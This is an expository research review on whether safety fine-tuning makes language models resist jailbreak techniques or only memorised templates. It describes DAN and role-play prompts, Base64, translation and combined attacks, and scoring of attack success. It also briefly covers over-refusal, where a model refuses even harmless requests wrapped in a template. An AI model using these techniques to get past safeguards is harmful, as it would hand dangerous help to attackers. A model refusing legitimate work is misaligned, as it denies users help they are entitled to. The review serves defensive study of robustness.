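# Do language models learn to resist attack techniques, or only the jailbreak templates they were trained on?

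## Jailbreaks, templates and training against them

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give harmful help that it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers defend against jailbreaks partly by training the model on examples of attacks paired with the responses they want, hoping it will also resist attacks outside the training set. Sometimes it does, but a model that resists one unfamiliar attack often fails against another. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns the wording of particular prompts, the techniques behind them, or something more general that depends little on which attacks the developer chose.

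### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network trained on an enormous corpus to predict the next piece of text. It picks up plenty from that corpus that a developer would not want it to repeat. The developer then fine-tunes the network by continuing the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) lists the usual steps as supervised fine-tuning, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward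 model. If people prefer a refusal over instructions for making a nerve agent, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests of that sort.

Some newer models also learn to reason about whether a request is safe before they answer it, a method known as deliberative alignment. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that none of this training deletes harmful knowledge and that it only makes models less likely to produce it. They infer this from studies of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning, so it is closer to an analogy than a finding about refusals. Still, the record of jailbreaking fits it well.

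Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested some of them on six models. When they asked about illegal activity without a jailbreak prompt, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT gave a real answer about 5% of the time. Adding a jailbreak prompt to the same questions raised that to 52% on average, and the most effective prompt raised it to 100%.

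### Templates and techniques

*SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model refuses, applies a transformation T, and submits T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P.

The transformation may be just a template, a fixed wording with a gap into which different harmful requests fit. The best-known family of templates is called DAN, for "do anything now". In the version that Shen and colleagues print, the user tells the model that it is now a character free of its maker's rules, and sets up a game in which the character loses points for every refusal. In a prompt that *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (2025) reproduces from earlier work, the user instead asks the model to play a dead grandmother who once worked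 as a security engineer, says how much they have missed her, mentions being sleepy, and asks for samples of code that would slip past a web firewall.

The DAN prompt is a list of forceful instructions to ignore rules, and the grandmother prompt is a sentimental bedtime scene. They share hardly any vocabulary, but they use the same technique. Both get the model to act as a particular individual whose part in the scene seems to permit the answer, which is roughly how Giarrusso and colleagues define role play.

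It matters whether a researcher counts techniques or templates. Shen and colleagues grouped their prompts by edit distance, the number of characters one must change to turn one text into another, and found 131 groups. The keyword "dan" ranks first in four of the eleven largest. Grouping prompts by wording can therefore make one technique look like several kinds of attack.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls each distinct technique a primitive and a combination of two or more primitives a composite attack. A variant is a composite with its details fixed, such as whether a prompt that uses structured data uses JSON or XML, and is what a tester actually sends. A template is then more or less a variant without the harmful request. Some primitives present the request itself, for example as a missing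 passage in a technical manual that the model is to complete. Others only support it, by adding a persona, encoding the text or asking a follow-up question once the model has replied.

The boundaries between primitives are partly a matter of taste. Giarrusso and colleagues list role play separately from fictional framing, in which the request sits inside a story or a joke, but the grandmother prompt could plausibly go under either. They also list subtypes of role play, such as playing a defined person and playing an imaginary AI. Any claim that a model has learned "a technique" is therefore vague in the same way.

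### Training on attacks

Xu and colleagues find that fine-tuning is among the most common defences against jailbreaks. The form of fine-tuning at issue here is adversarial training.

1. The developer collects attacks: public templates, prompts from hired testers, or prompts that another model generates.
2. The developer pairs each attack with the response the model should have given, usually a refusal or a safe partial answer. Most sets also need harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers.
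3. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the wanted response becomes more probable after each prompt.
4. The developer attacks the new model, partly with held-out attacks, which are attacks kept out of the training set for this purpose.

A paper can describe several kinds of test as a test on unseen attacks, but what each one measures depends on what the developer held out of training. Putting new harmful requests in old templates tests almost nothing about resistance to new attacks. If a model was trained on some role-play attacks, a newly worded one tests whether its resistance carries over to different wording. To test whether resistance carries over to a different technique, the developer has to remove every example of that technique from the training set. For translation, that means removing all translation attacks and then attacking in a language such as Zulu. Combining two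 techniques that appeared only separately in training tests whether the model can resist them together.

### Attack success rate and the judge

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the simple version, the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total. Suppose a tester puts 20 harmful requests into each of 10 templates, which makes 200 prompts, and the model gives harmful answers to 120 of them, an ASR of 60%. After training on those templates, it gives 6 harmful answers, an ASR of 3%. The tester then writes 10 new templates and gets 90 harmful answers out of 200, an ASR of 45%, so most of the gain didn't carry over to the new templates. If the new templates had produced only 10 harmful answers, an ASR of 5%, some of the resistance would have carried over, and the tester would want to know what the old and new templates had in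 common.

Other studies count requests instead of prompts, and score a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. This makes an ASR hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

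Experiments also need a judge to decide which answers count as harmful, and in large experiments the judge is nearly always a program. Early judges looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. Newer ones use a language model to grade the answer against the original request. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Hmong and Guarani, and sent them to three small open-weight models. Phrase matching scored the attack at 96.0%, while a language-model judge that checked for refusal and then rated how specific and convincing the answer was scored it at 2.7%. For one of the models, they read the 50 selected answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The two scores measure different things, though the gap reflects the whole scoring procedure, including how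 it picks among several answers, and nobody had validated that particular language-model judge.

Better judges exist, though none is close to perfect. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in a set made by its own developers. JADES also did best on a harder set of 330 responses, from which another team had excluded outright refusals. On that set, only 64.7% of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge marked as successes were also labeled successes by humans.

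Judge errors distort the ASR predictably. If a share *a* of attacks succeeds, and the judge flags a share *t* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, the reported ASR will be about *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 600 hand-labelled responses and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. With those error rates, a true ASR of 50% would be reported as about 39%, and a perfectly robust model would still score about 2%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that the errors can differ between the systems being compared. This is a concern for tests before and after training, since training may change the style of a model's answers as well as their content.

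A low attack success rate (ASR) should also be checked against how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how adding more and more safety feedback pushes models towards this over-refusal. The key test for adversarial training is a wrapped benign prompt, which is a harmless request placed inside a jailbreak template, because a model that refuses it is reacting to the template.

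### Where the question came from

Much of the later debate starts from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They tried about thirty prompt methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. They proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

The reason they call "competing objectives" is that a chat model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Asking GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic acceptance worked on 22% of the requests, because a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", the success rate fell to 6%.

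The other reason is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. GPT-4 can read Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form. The Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests on GPT-4 and 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand the encoding.

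Combined attacks did far better than their parts. On GPT-4, Base64 alone succeeded on 34% of the requests, and the enthusiastic opening and a ban on the usual phrases of refusal each succeeded on 25% or fewer. Together, the three succeeded on 56%. The strongest combination reached 94%, and an attacker who could choose the best method for each request succeeded on all 32.

Shida and colleagues report a similar jump on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with a combination. This is only weak additional evidence, because the test used just 70 prompts and the percentages match one and then five harm categories breached out of seven.

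Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their two explanations a prominent hypothesis about a poorly understood problem. Mismatched generalisation implies that safety training fails on inputs it does not cover, but it leaves open how much a single training example covers, which might be one sentence or all role play.

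Two early cases seem to support different answers. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Three popular role-play templates worked on 50% to 75% of requests with GPT-4, but on 0%, 0% and 9% with Claude. (The 9% is from the paper's table; its text gives zero for all role play.) Claude also refused a harmless control request inside these templates, while Base64 still worked on 38% of harmful requests. Claude seems to have learned to resist one technique, role play, although the templates were public and Anthropic may have trained on those exact texts.

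The other case is the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues found that the average attack success rate of prompts from the largest groups had dropped from 69% in the March version to 10%. When a template no longer worked, the new version refused even a request to add 1 and 1 inside it. But typing errors in 5% of the words brought the average back up to 39%, which suggests that the defence was closer to recognising known texts. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard. It could have been a filter in front of the model, in which case the drop is not evidence about what training teaches.

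What a developer should collect depends on what training teaches the model to resist. If it teaches resistance to particular wordings, the developer needs a continual supply of new prompts, because an attacker can reword faster than anyone can retrain. If it teaches resistance to techniques, collecting a long list of prompts is mostly wasted effort, and the money should go into finding techniques that the training set lacks. Timm and colleagues could build more than a hundred million variants from 67 primitives, so the list of techniques is at least short enough to work through. If robustness comes mainly from recognising the harmful request whatever text surrounds it, neither more prompts nor more techniques would be the best use of the budget.

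## The competing accounts and what each predicts

Take a harmful request x, such as a request for a phishing email. An attacker who combines several primitives applies them one after another, so the prompt that reaches the model is

p = t_k(… t_2(t_1(x)))

where each t is one primitive in some particular wording. If t_1 is role play and t_2 is translation into Zulu, p is a scene written entirely in Zulu. In the opposite order, p is an English scene with a line of Zulu in it. The notation leaves out follow-up questions, but it is good enough for stating the four main accounts, which disagree about which property of p decides whether a trained model resists it.

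### Four accounts

On the memorisation account, robustness to a prompt p depends on the largest value of s(p, q) for any training prompt q, where s(p, q) measures how similar the two texts are. This is plausible because fine-tuning reinforces any feature that separates the attacks from ordinary requests, and a few characteristic words are often enough to separate them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports something similar in defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. A defence called StruQ raised false alarms on 70–71% of harmless inputs that contained trigger words. Attacks that removed the trigger words by encoding their text got past the defences 81–86% of the time. But spotting injected instructions is a different task from refusing harmful requests, so this supports the account only by analogy.

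The memorisation account also needs a strict definition of "close". The DAN and grandmother prompts are close in meaning, since both use role play. If s counts that kind of closeness, the memorisation account becomes the primitives account, so s must measure wording for the two to be separate claims.

On the primitives account, a model forms an internal feature for each technique, such as role play or translation, and a new wording or combination activates the same features. Robustness therefore depends on whether the training set covered each t in p, in any wording. Timm and colleagues work on a related assumption when they build attacks. They adapt published prompts instead of copying them, because they expect that providers have patched the exact texts but that the underlying mechanism still works. This is decent evidence that techniques are the right unit for describing attacks, but poor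 evidence that models learn them, since a patch that stops a text but not its mechanism is what the memorisation account predicts. Even if the primitives account is right, a model with features for 67 techniques might have no defence against a new one, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes the space of jailbreaks as open-ended and hard to enumerate in advance.

According to the diversity account, robustness depends on the size and spread of the training set, regardless of which techniques it contains. A narrow set leaves the model many shortcuts, and each new kind of example rules some of them out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They object that most adversarial training simulates failures with fixed harmful answers or fixed pairs of prompts, which makes the model misbehave in much the same way each time. Their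 method perturbs the model's internal activations to produce many different kinds of harmful behaviour, then trains against them. They measure variety in the meanings of the model's outputs, so their work supports diversity in a broad sense but does not show whether prompts should vary in wording or in technique.

According to the harm-recognition account, resistance depends on whether the model can recover the harmful request x from the jailbreak prompt p. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model refuses x but responds differently to p, although the added framing leaves the intent of x unchanged. A model that responded to p as it does to x would need no knowledge of attacks. Consistent with this, *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that rescales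 selected attention heads, rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, compared with 96.6% when the training set also contained two families of jailbreak.

However, recognising that a request is harmful isn't enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues asked each model whether the 360 harmful requests in their test set were harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled or blocked all 360 as harmful, and Grok 4.5 did so for 359. A random search over combinations of primitives still found 18 jailbreaks for Gemini and 63 for Grok that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Either the models failed to recover x from p, or they recovered it and answered anyway.

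Studies of model internals suggest that a model can fail to recognise a harmful request, or recognise it and still not refuse. *HARC* (2026) finds that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a model could register harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that persuasive prompts sometimes make a model represent a harmful request as harmless. The harm-recognition account therefore requires both that the model recovers the harmful request behind a prompt and that recovering it leads to refusal. An attacker can target either step. *DoubtProbe* points out that role play and indirection act on the process of interpretation that such a defence relies on.

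These accounts can overlap. The diversity account describes the training set and the harm-recognition account describes the finished model, so the first could explain the second. If every training example contains a harmful request and everything else varies, the request is the only consistent feature the model can learn. A model may also refuse famous templates because it memorized them and handle everything else in some other way. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the robustness each account explains.

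### Six primitives and two training sets

Suppose a researcher builds two training corpora from six primitives, A to F. Corpus 1 contains the combinations AB, AC, CD and EF, which cover all six primitives. Corpus 2 contains AB, AC, AD and BD, which leave out E and F. Each corpus has 1,000 prompts, 250 per combination, and the researcher matches the two corpora in length and lexical variety. The AB prompts are the same in both. The researcher then fine-tunes one copy of the same base model on each corpus, which gives model 1 and model 2.

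There are four tests.

- AB: new harmful requests in the AB templates from training.
- BC: a combination that neither model has seen, although both have seen B and C in other combinations. Every primitive has a new wording.
- CE: another combination that neither model has seen, again in new wording. Both models have seen C, but only model 1 has seen E.
- A wrapped benign prompt: a request for a bread recipe in the AB templates from training.

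| Account | AB | BC | CE | Harmless request in AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Both resist | Neither resists | Neither resists | Both refuse |
| Primitives | Both resist | Both resist | Model 1 resists better | Both tend to refuse |
| Diversity | Both resist | Both resist about equally | Both resist about equally | No firm prediction, but no difference between the models |
| Harm recognition | Both resist | Both resist if they can recover x | Both resist if they can recover x | Both answer |

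All the accounts predict success on AB, the easiest of these tests to run, so it can't separate them. BC separates the memorisation account from the others. A drop from BC to CE might only mean that CE is a stronger attack, so on CE the researcher should compare the two models with each other. An advantage for model 1 on CE that it does not have on BC would favour the primitives account.

That advantage could be small even if the primitives account is correct, because the account doesn't specify how features combine. Suppose a model detects a technique 80% of the time if the technique was in its training set and 10% of the time if not, independently for each technique. If detecting one technique is enough for a refusal, model 1 resists CE with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and model 2 with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the model has to detect both,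 the probabilities are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, a gap of 56 points. Testing E alone would give 0.8 for model 1 and 0.1 for model 2 in either case, so a researcher who finds only a small gap on CE should run that test before rejecting the primitives account.

The harm-recognition account can also predict a gap on CE. If E is a cipher, training on EF might make model 1 better at recovering x, and so at noticing harmful requests written in that cipher. Harmful prompts alone would not distinguish this from a feature for the technique, but adding harmless ones might. A model that refuses because it has detected the cipher will also refuse an enciphered request for a bread recipe, whereas a model that decodes the request will supply the recipe.

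Answering the wrapped benign prompt doesn't rule out the primitives account, because a model could have a feature for role play and refuse only when it also detects harm. Training can produce this pattern directly if the corpus contains harmless requests in attack templates with helpful answers. Refusing the bread recipe is therefore stronger evidence than answering it, because a refusal shows that the model is reacting to the wrapper, as GPT-3.5 seemed to when it declined to add 1 and 1. The researcher could then reword the AB template and ask for the recipe again to find out whether the model is reacting to the wording or to the technique.

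The contrast between BC and CE comes from research on compositional generalisation, which is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) recommends splitting a dataset so that the parts, called atoms, are about equally common in training and test, while the combinations, called compounds, differ as much as possible. Its measure of how far the atoms differ is

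D = 1 − Σ √(p_a · q_a)

where p_a and q_a are the shares of atom a in the training and test data. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with nothing in common give 1.

In corpus 1, B makes up 1/8 of all primitive uses and C makes up 1/4. In corpus 2 these shares are swapped. B and C each make up half of the primitives in a BC test, so D is about 0.40 for both corpora. That is far above the 0.02 limit that *Measuring Compositional Generalization* sets for its own benchmark, because a test on one combination necessarily leaves out most of the primitives. But D is the same for both models, so BC is a fair control. For CE, D stays at 0.40 for corpus 1 and rises to 0.75 for corpus 2.

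*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) uses a looser rule, that every atom in the test must appear at least once in training. BC meets it for both corpora, and CE meets it only for corpus 1. For model 2, CE therefore tests attacks that contain a part the model never trained on, which is harder than recombining old parts.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Matching the length and vocabulary of the prompts rules out only a couple of alternative explanations for a difference between model 1 and model 2. To attribute the difference to the techniques in their training sets, a researcher also has to keep other factors the same.

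- Corpus size. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that the volume of data mattered more than its variety, so a corpus with more techniques and more prompts could win on size alone.
- Harmful topics. Both corpora should contain the same harmful requests, and the test should use different ones. Otherwise model 1 might do better on CE because it has seen more requests about, say, explosives.
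- Attack strength. The researcher should measure how often each combination works on the base model. If the base model already refuses nearly all EF prompts, training on them teaches it little about E. If it already refuses nearly all CE prompts, the test has no room to show a difference.
- Safe answers. The responses paired with the attacks should be the same in content and style, and the training method should be the same too.
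- Refusal rate. The two models should refuse harmless requests equally often, or model 1's advantage on CE might be mere over-refusal.
- Earlier exposure. If the base model's developer had already trained it on E, model 2 would know E as well, and the gap on CE could vanish even if the primitives account were correct.

Han and colleagues show that the same attack prompts can produce broad or narrow robustness, depending on the training procedure. They took 100 harmful requests, with jailbroken versions of each, and trained models on them in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals that the original model had given to the plain requests. In the second, the model being trained wrote its own answers to the jailbreaks, and a frozen copy of the original model scored each token by how likely it would have been in reply to the plain request. The second method resisted nearly 99%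 of attacks on requests kept out of training, even though the attacking model had been trained to break it. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse against its own attacker, which Han and colleagues attribute to memorising surface forms. Evidence of memorisation might therefore reflect ordinary fine-tuning and have little bearing on what models can learn from a set of attacks.

Earlier exposure is probably the hardest to control, since developers rarely publish the attacks they trained on. Measuring the base model's response to each primitive gives some indication of exposure, but a model may resist a technique it never trained on. A researcher could also invent a technique to use as E. The model is unlikely to have seen it before, but it may differ from the techniques attackers really use.

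### Why coverage and diversity rise together

Corpus 1 is more diverse than corpus 2 because it covers more primitives, and better matching can't repair this flaw in the example.

Timm and colleagues offer a way to measure this. To avoid counting near-duplicate jailbreaks as separate discoveries, they define the overlap between two attacks as the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either. AB and AC share one of three primitives, so their overlap is 1/3, while AB and EF have an overlap of 0. Timm and colleagues then compute an effective number of distinct attacks, which for n equally weighted attacks is n² divided by the sum of all the overlaps. The sum counts each attack's overlap of 1 with itself once and the overlap between each pair twice. Both corpora have four combinations, but corpus 1 has 16 / 5.33, or 3.0, effectively distinct combinations and corpus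 2 has 16 / 7.33, or 2.2.

Choosing different combinations would not close the gap. Any four different pairs drawn from four primitives include at least four cases where two pairs share a primitive, while any four pairs that cover six primitives include at most three. With the number of combinations fixed at four, covering six primitives instead of four therefore always reduces overlap.

If model 1 does better on CE, a supporter of the diversity account could attribute this to corpus 1 being more varied. Comparing the models on BC partly tests that explanation, since a general benefit from variety should help model 1 there too. But if both models already resist almost every BC prompt, the comparison would not show an advantage.

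Giving the two corpora the same structure and changing only which techniques they contain seems clearly better than comparing a broad corpus with a narrow one. Replacing D with E throughout corpus 2 gives AB, AC, AE and BE, which has the same number of primitives and the same overlaps. The researcher then tests both models on CD and CE, neither of which appears in either corpus. The primitives account predicts that the model trained with D does better on CD and the model trained with E does better on CE, while the diversity account predicts no difference. D and E would still need to be about equally strong, but the researcher can check that in advance. *TRIDENT* (2025) varies jailbreak tactics while holding lexical variety and the range of harmful content constant, but it compares more tactics with fewer.

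Another problem is that researchers have no single agreed measure of diversity, as *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The most common measure, the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the prompts, does not separate variety in what attackers ask for from variety in how they ask. In that work, rewarding the attack generator for varied style improved its results on the style measure, and rewarding it for overall variety improved its results on the overall measure. A study that reports that diversity did or did not help has therefore tested one of several properties that go by that name.

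Diversity may also make recombination possible. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) found that training on a wider variety of item types helped a model with new combinations. It also found, across one group of 24 datasets, that accuracy rose with the divergence between training and test compounds (a correlation of 0.94), although researchers had treated that divergence as a measure of difficulty. The paper suggests that a large divergence sometimes means a harder test and sometimes means a training set that gives broader support for the test cases. If the same is true of jailbreaks, variety is partly a cause of learning techniques, so the two are not fully separate explanations of robustness.

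Researchers can still isolate the effect of varied training data in some settings. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies guard models, separate models that check another model for bad behaviour. It compares the failures caught by a group of guard models, each trained on a different extra dataset, with those caught by a single guard model trained on all of these datasets. The main difference is therefore the variety within one model's training. Variety reliably helped to detect scheming, but it made little difference or did some harm on other kinds of failure. This counts against the strongest form of the diversity account, which predicts that any broad mixture should help everywhere, though a guard model's task is different from a chat model's.

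### Precedents from image classifiers

Researchers faced a similar problem with image classifiers years before chatbots. An attacker can change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same object. Adversarial training on such images made classifiers more robust to the kind of change they trained on, and in 2019 two groups studied how it affected robustness to other kinds.

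*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained image classifiers on each of five types of change, at a range of strengths. It then tested every classifier against 32 attacks, which covered several strengths of each type. Three of the types add noise under a limit on its size. The L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, the L1 limit caps the total change, and the L2 limit falls between the two. The other two types are elastic distortion, which shifts parts of the image around, and changes to the image's JPEG representation.

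Training on strong elastic distortions improved accuracy against strong elastic distortions but reduced it against all the other attack types. Compared with L∞ training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. Some attack types were therefore more useful to train on than others, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the choice of attacks makes no difference.

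Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of attack strengths in such a comparison can make partial transfer look like no transfer. When they deliberately omitted some attacks from their own results, including the weak elastic ones, training on other attacks seemed to give almost no robustness to elastic distortion. The full results showed that it did protect against the weak versions.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model could resist several types of attack at once. They began with an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label with high probability, while many others are each very weakly correlated with it and are useful only when added together. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can resist tiny changes to every feature, but an attacker can fool it with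 one large change. Adding up the weak features instead protects against one large change, but tiny changes to all of them can reverse the total. Tramèr and Boneh proved that at suitable attack sizes no classifier for this task can have an average error below 1/2 across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label.

The trade-off was less extreme on real images. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a model trained on L∞ noise was right 71.0% of the time under L∞ attack, and one trained on L1 noise was right 66.2% of the time under L1 attack. With no trade-off, a single model could have reached 66.2% against an attacker who picked the worse noise for each image. The best model trained on both reached 61.1%. It classified all its training images correctly, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that models trained on both may memorise more because they can't find features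 that resist both attacks.

Their most relevant result for composite jailbreaks comes from combining two attacks. They trained models on both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, then let the attacker mix weaker versions of the two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one type per image and 62.6% when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR10 it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, roughly as their theory predicted. Training on both parts of an attack was sometimes enough to resist the combination, depending on how the parts interacted.

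Later evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposed another way of training on several types of perturbation at once, and stressed that robustness figures depend on restarting attacks many times and using a broad set of them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built four new attacks to simulate an unpredictable adversary and found that existing defences gave little protection. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained directly on combinations of changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and reported robustness to each change and any combination of them. Training on combinations may therefore work where training on separate changes is not enough, at least when the list of changes is short and fixed.

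The lessons about method also apply to language. A jailbreak study should match the strength of its attacks, or it could easily repeat the problem of the missing weak distortions. It should also test combinations directly, even when the training set covers all the parts, and check whether gaining resistance to one technique reduced resistance to another.

The theory applies much less well to language models. The impossibility proof requires two attacks that destroy different kinds of evidence about the label, so a model that relies on either kind is vulnerable to one of the attacks. A jailbreak usually has to preserve the harmful request in some form, or the model could not fulfil it. A model that recovers the request could in principle resist both role play and translation, with no trade-off between them. Language models are more likely to face a trade-off between resisting attacks and answering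 harmless requests.

Role play also has no measurable size, as noise does. A researcher can use the success rate on the base model as a substitute, but that figure depends on the judge and the choice of requests. Kang and colleagues generated new adversarial images against the current classifier at every training step, so the attacks kept adapting to it, whereas a model fine-tuned on a fixed corpus of jailbreaks is trained on the same texts throughout. An attack on a picture of a swan also leaves the correct label unchanged, while a fictional frame can change what a good answer would be. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

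## Whether new jailbreaks reuse old techniques

The primitives account is useful to a developer only if attackers keep reusing the same techniques, because a model that has learned to resist the old ones may have no defence against a new one. Several groups have sorted jailbreaks by technique and found that most fit a fairly short list. That is encouraging, but the groups had usually written the list themselves, sometimes after looking at the same attacks.

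### Sorting attacks by hand

In *WildTeaming* (2024), Jiang and colleagues mined jailbreak tactics from users' conversations with chatbots. An advantage is that the tactics come from what users wrote rather than from a researcher's list, although somebody still has to decide when two prompts count as the same tactic.

Giarrusso and colleagues collected new attacks by giving 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The students' nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased or dangerous answers and to reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations with about three attack prompts each, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them.

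The researchers then labelled every conversation by hand, using seven families of technique with up to two levels of subcategories. They took the categories from earlier papers and refined them using the attacks from this exercise. They report that most conversations received several labels, but don't give the exact share. Their counts for the seven families and a separate class of automated attacks add up to 2,347 across the 1,254 conversations that used any technique, an average of nearly 1.9 of these groups per conversation.

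Role play was the most common technique in combined attacks, with 331 occurrences. In 240 of these, the student asked the model to act as an imaginary AI, a variant Giarrusso and colleagues call "virtual AI". The next most common techniques were telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions (244) and giving the request a harmless-sounding context such as academic research (240).

This is decent evidence that people combine familiar techniques when they have two hours and a small model to attack. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, since the students all took the same course and some just tried DAN prompts. The annotators found no technique in 110 conversations, so they weren't forcing a label onto every conversation. But their results have no category for techniques outside the scheme, which is where a new one would have been recorded.

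A survey by Zhou, Sun and Meng, *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sorts 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers by the weakness they exploit. The four types of weakness are unfamiliar kinds of input, patterns of human behaviour that the model learned in training, its limited attention, and its tendency to continue an answer the way it began. All three authors labelled each method independently and then settled their disagreements. They left out minor variations on earlier methods, so the survey probably understates how much attackers copy. Even the supposedly novel methods fit four types, which is some evidence of reuse, though the broader the types are, the weaker that evidence is.

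### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has the most formal scheme for classifying jailbreaks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out its rules in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They classify attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, not by the harm the attacker is after. They built a tree of categories by alternating between top-down drafting and bottom-up refinement until the tree stopped changing. The scheme covers attacks that override the model's rules directly (often with a persona), reword the request, encode or format it, or rely on how the attacker arranges the instructions within one prompt.

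The finished tree has four families, divided into eight categories and then into seventeen mechanisms. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used the tree unchanged in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* to choose attacks for a test of eight open-weight models. They implemented twelve attacks, at least one from each category, and reported results for eleven.

Unlike Giarrusso and colleagues, the MLCommons team gives each attack exactly one label, according to its dominant mechanism. This prevents double counting and makes success rates comparable between releases. However, a composite attack keeps only one label or, if no mechanism dominates, stays out of the taxonomy until a future version. This is a serious limitation for studying whether attackers recombine old techniques, because most of the students' conversations had several labels.

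Under another, more helpful rule, the maintainers should add a new leaf to the tree when a new mechanism appears and leave existing attacks where they are. If they follow it, the number of leaves added in each release will roughly measure how often attackers invent a new mechanism.

MLCommons publishes the taxonomy, but it does not say which attacks it implemented and keeps the prompts and code secret. In the benchmark paper, Maple and colleagues give two reasons for this: publishing the attacks would help people misuse them, and a developer could train on the exact prompts and raise a model's score without making the model more robust. The second reason assumes that a model can learn particular prompts without learning to resist attacks in general. Keeping the prompts secret is a precaution against that possibility, but it is not evidence for the memorisation account.

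Because the attacks are secret, outsiders can't relabel them to check the classification. But MLCommons lets authorised auditors see the material, and one member organisation has reviewed the implementations.

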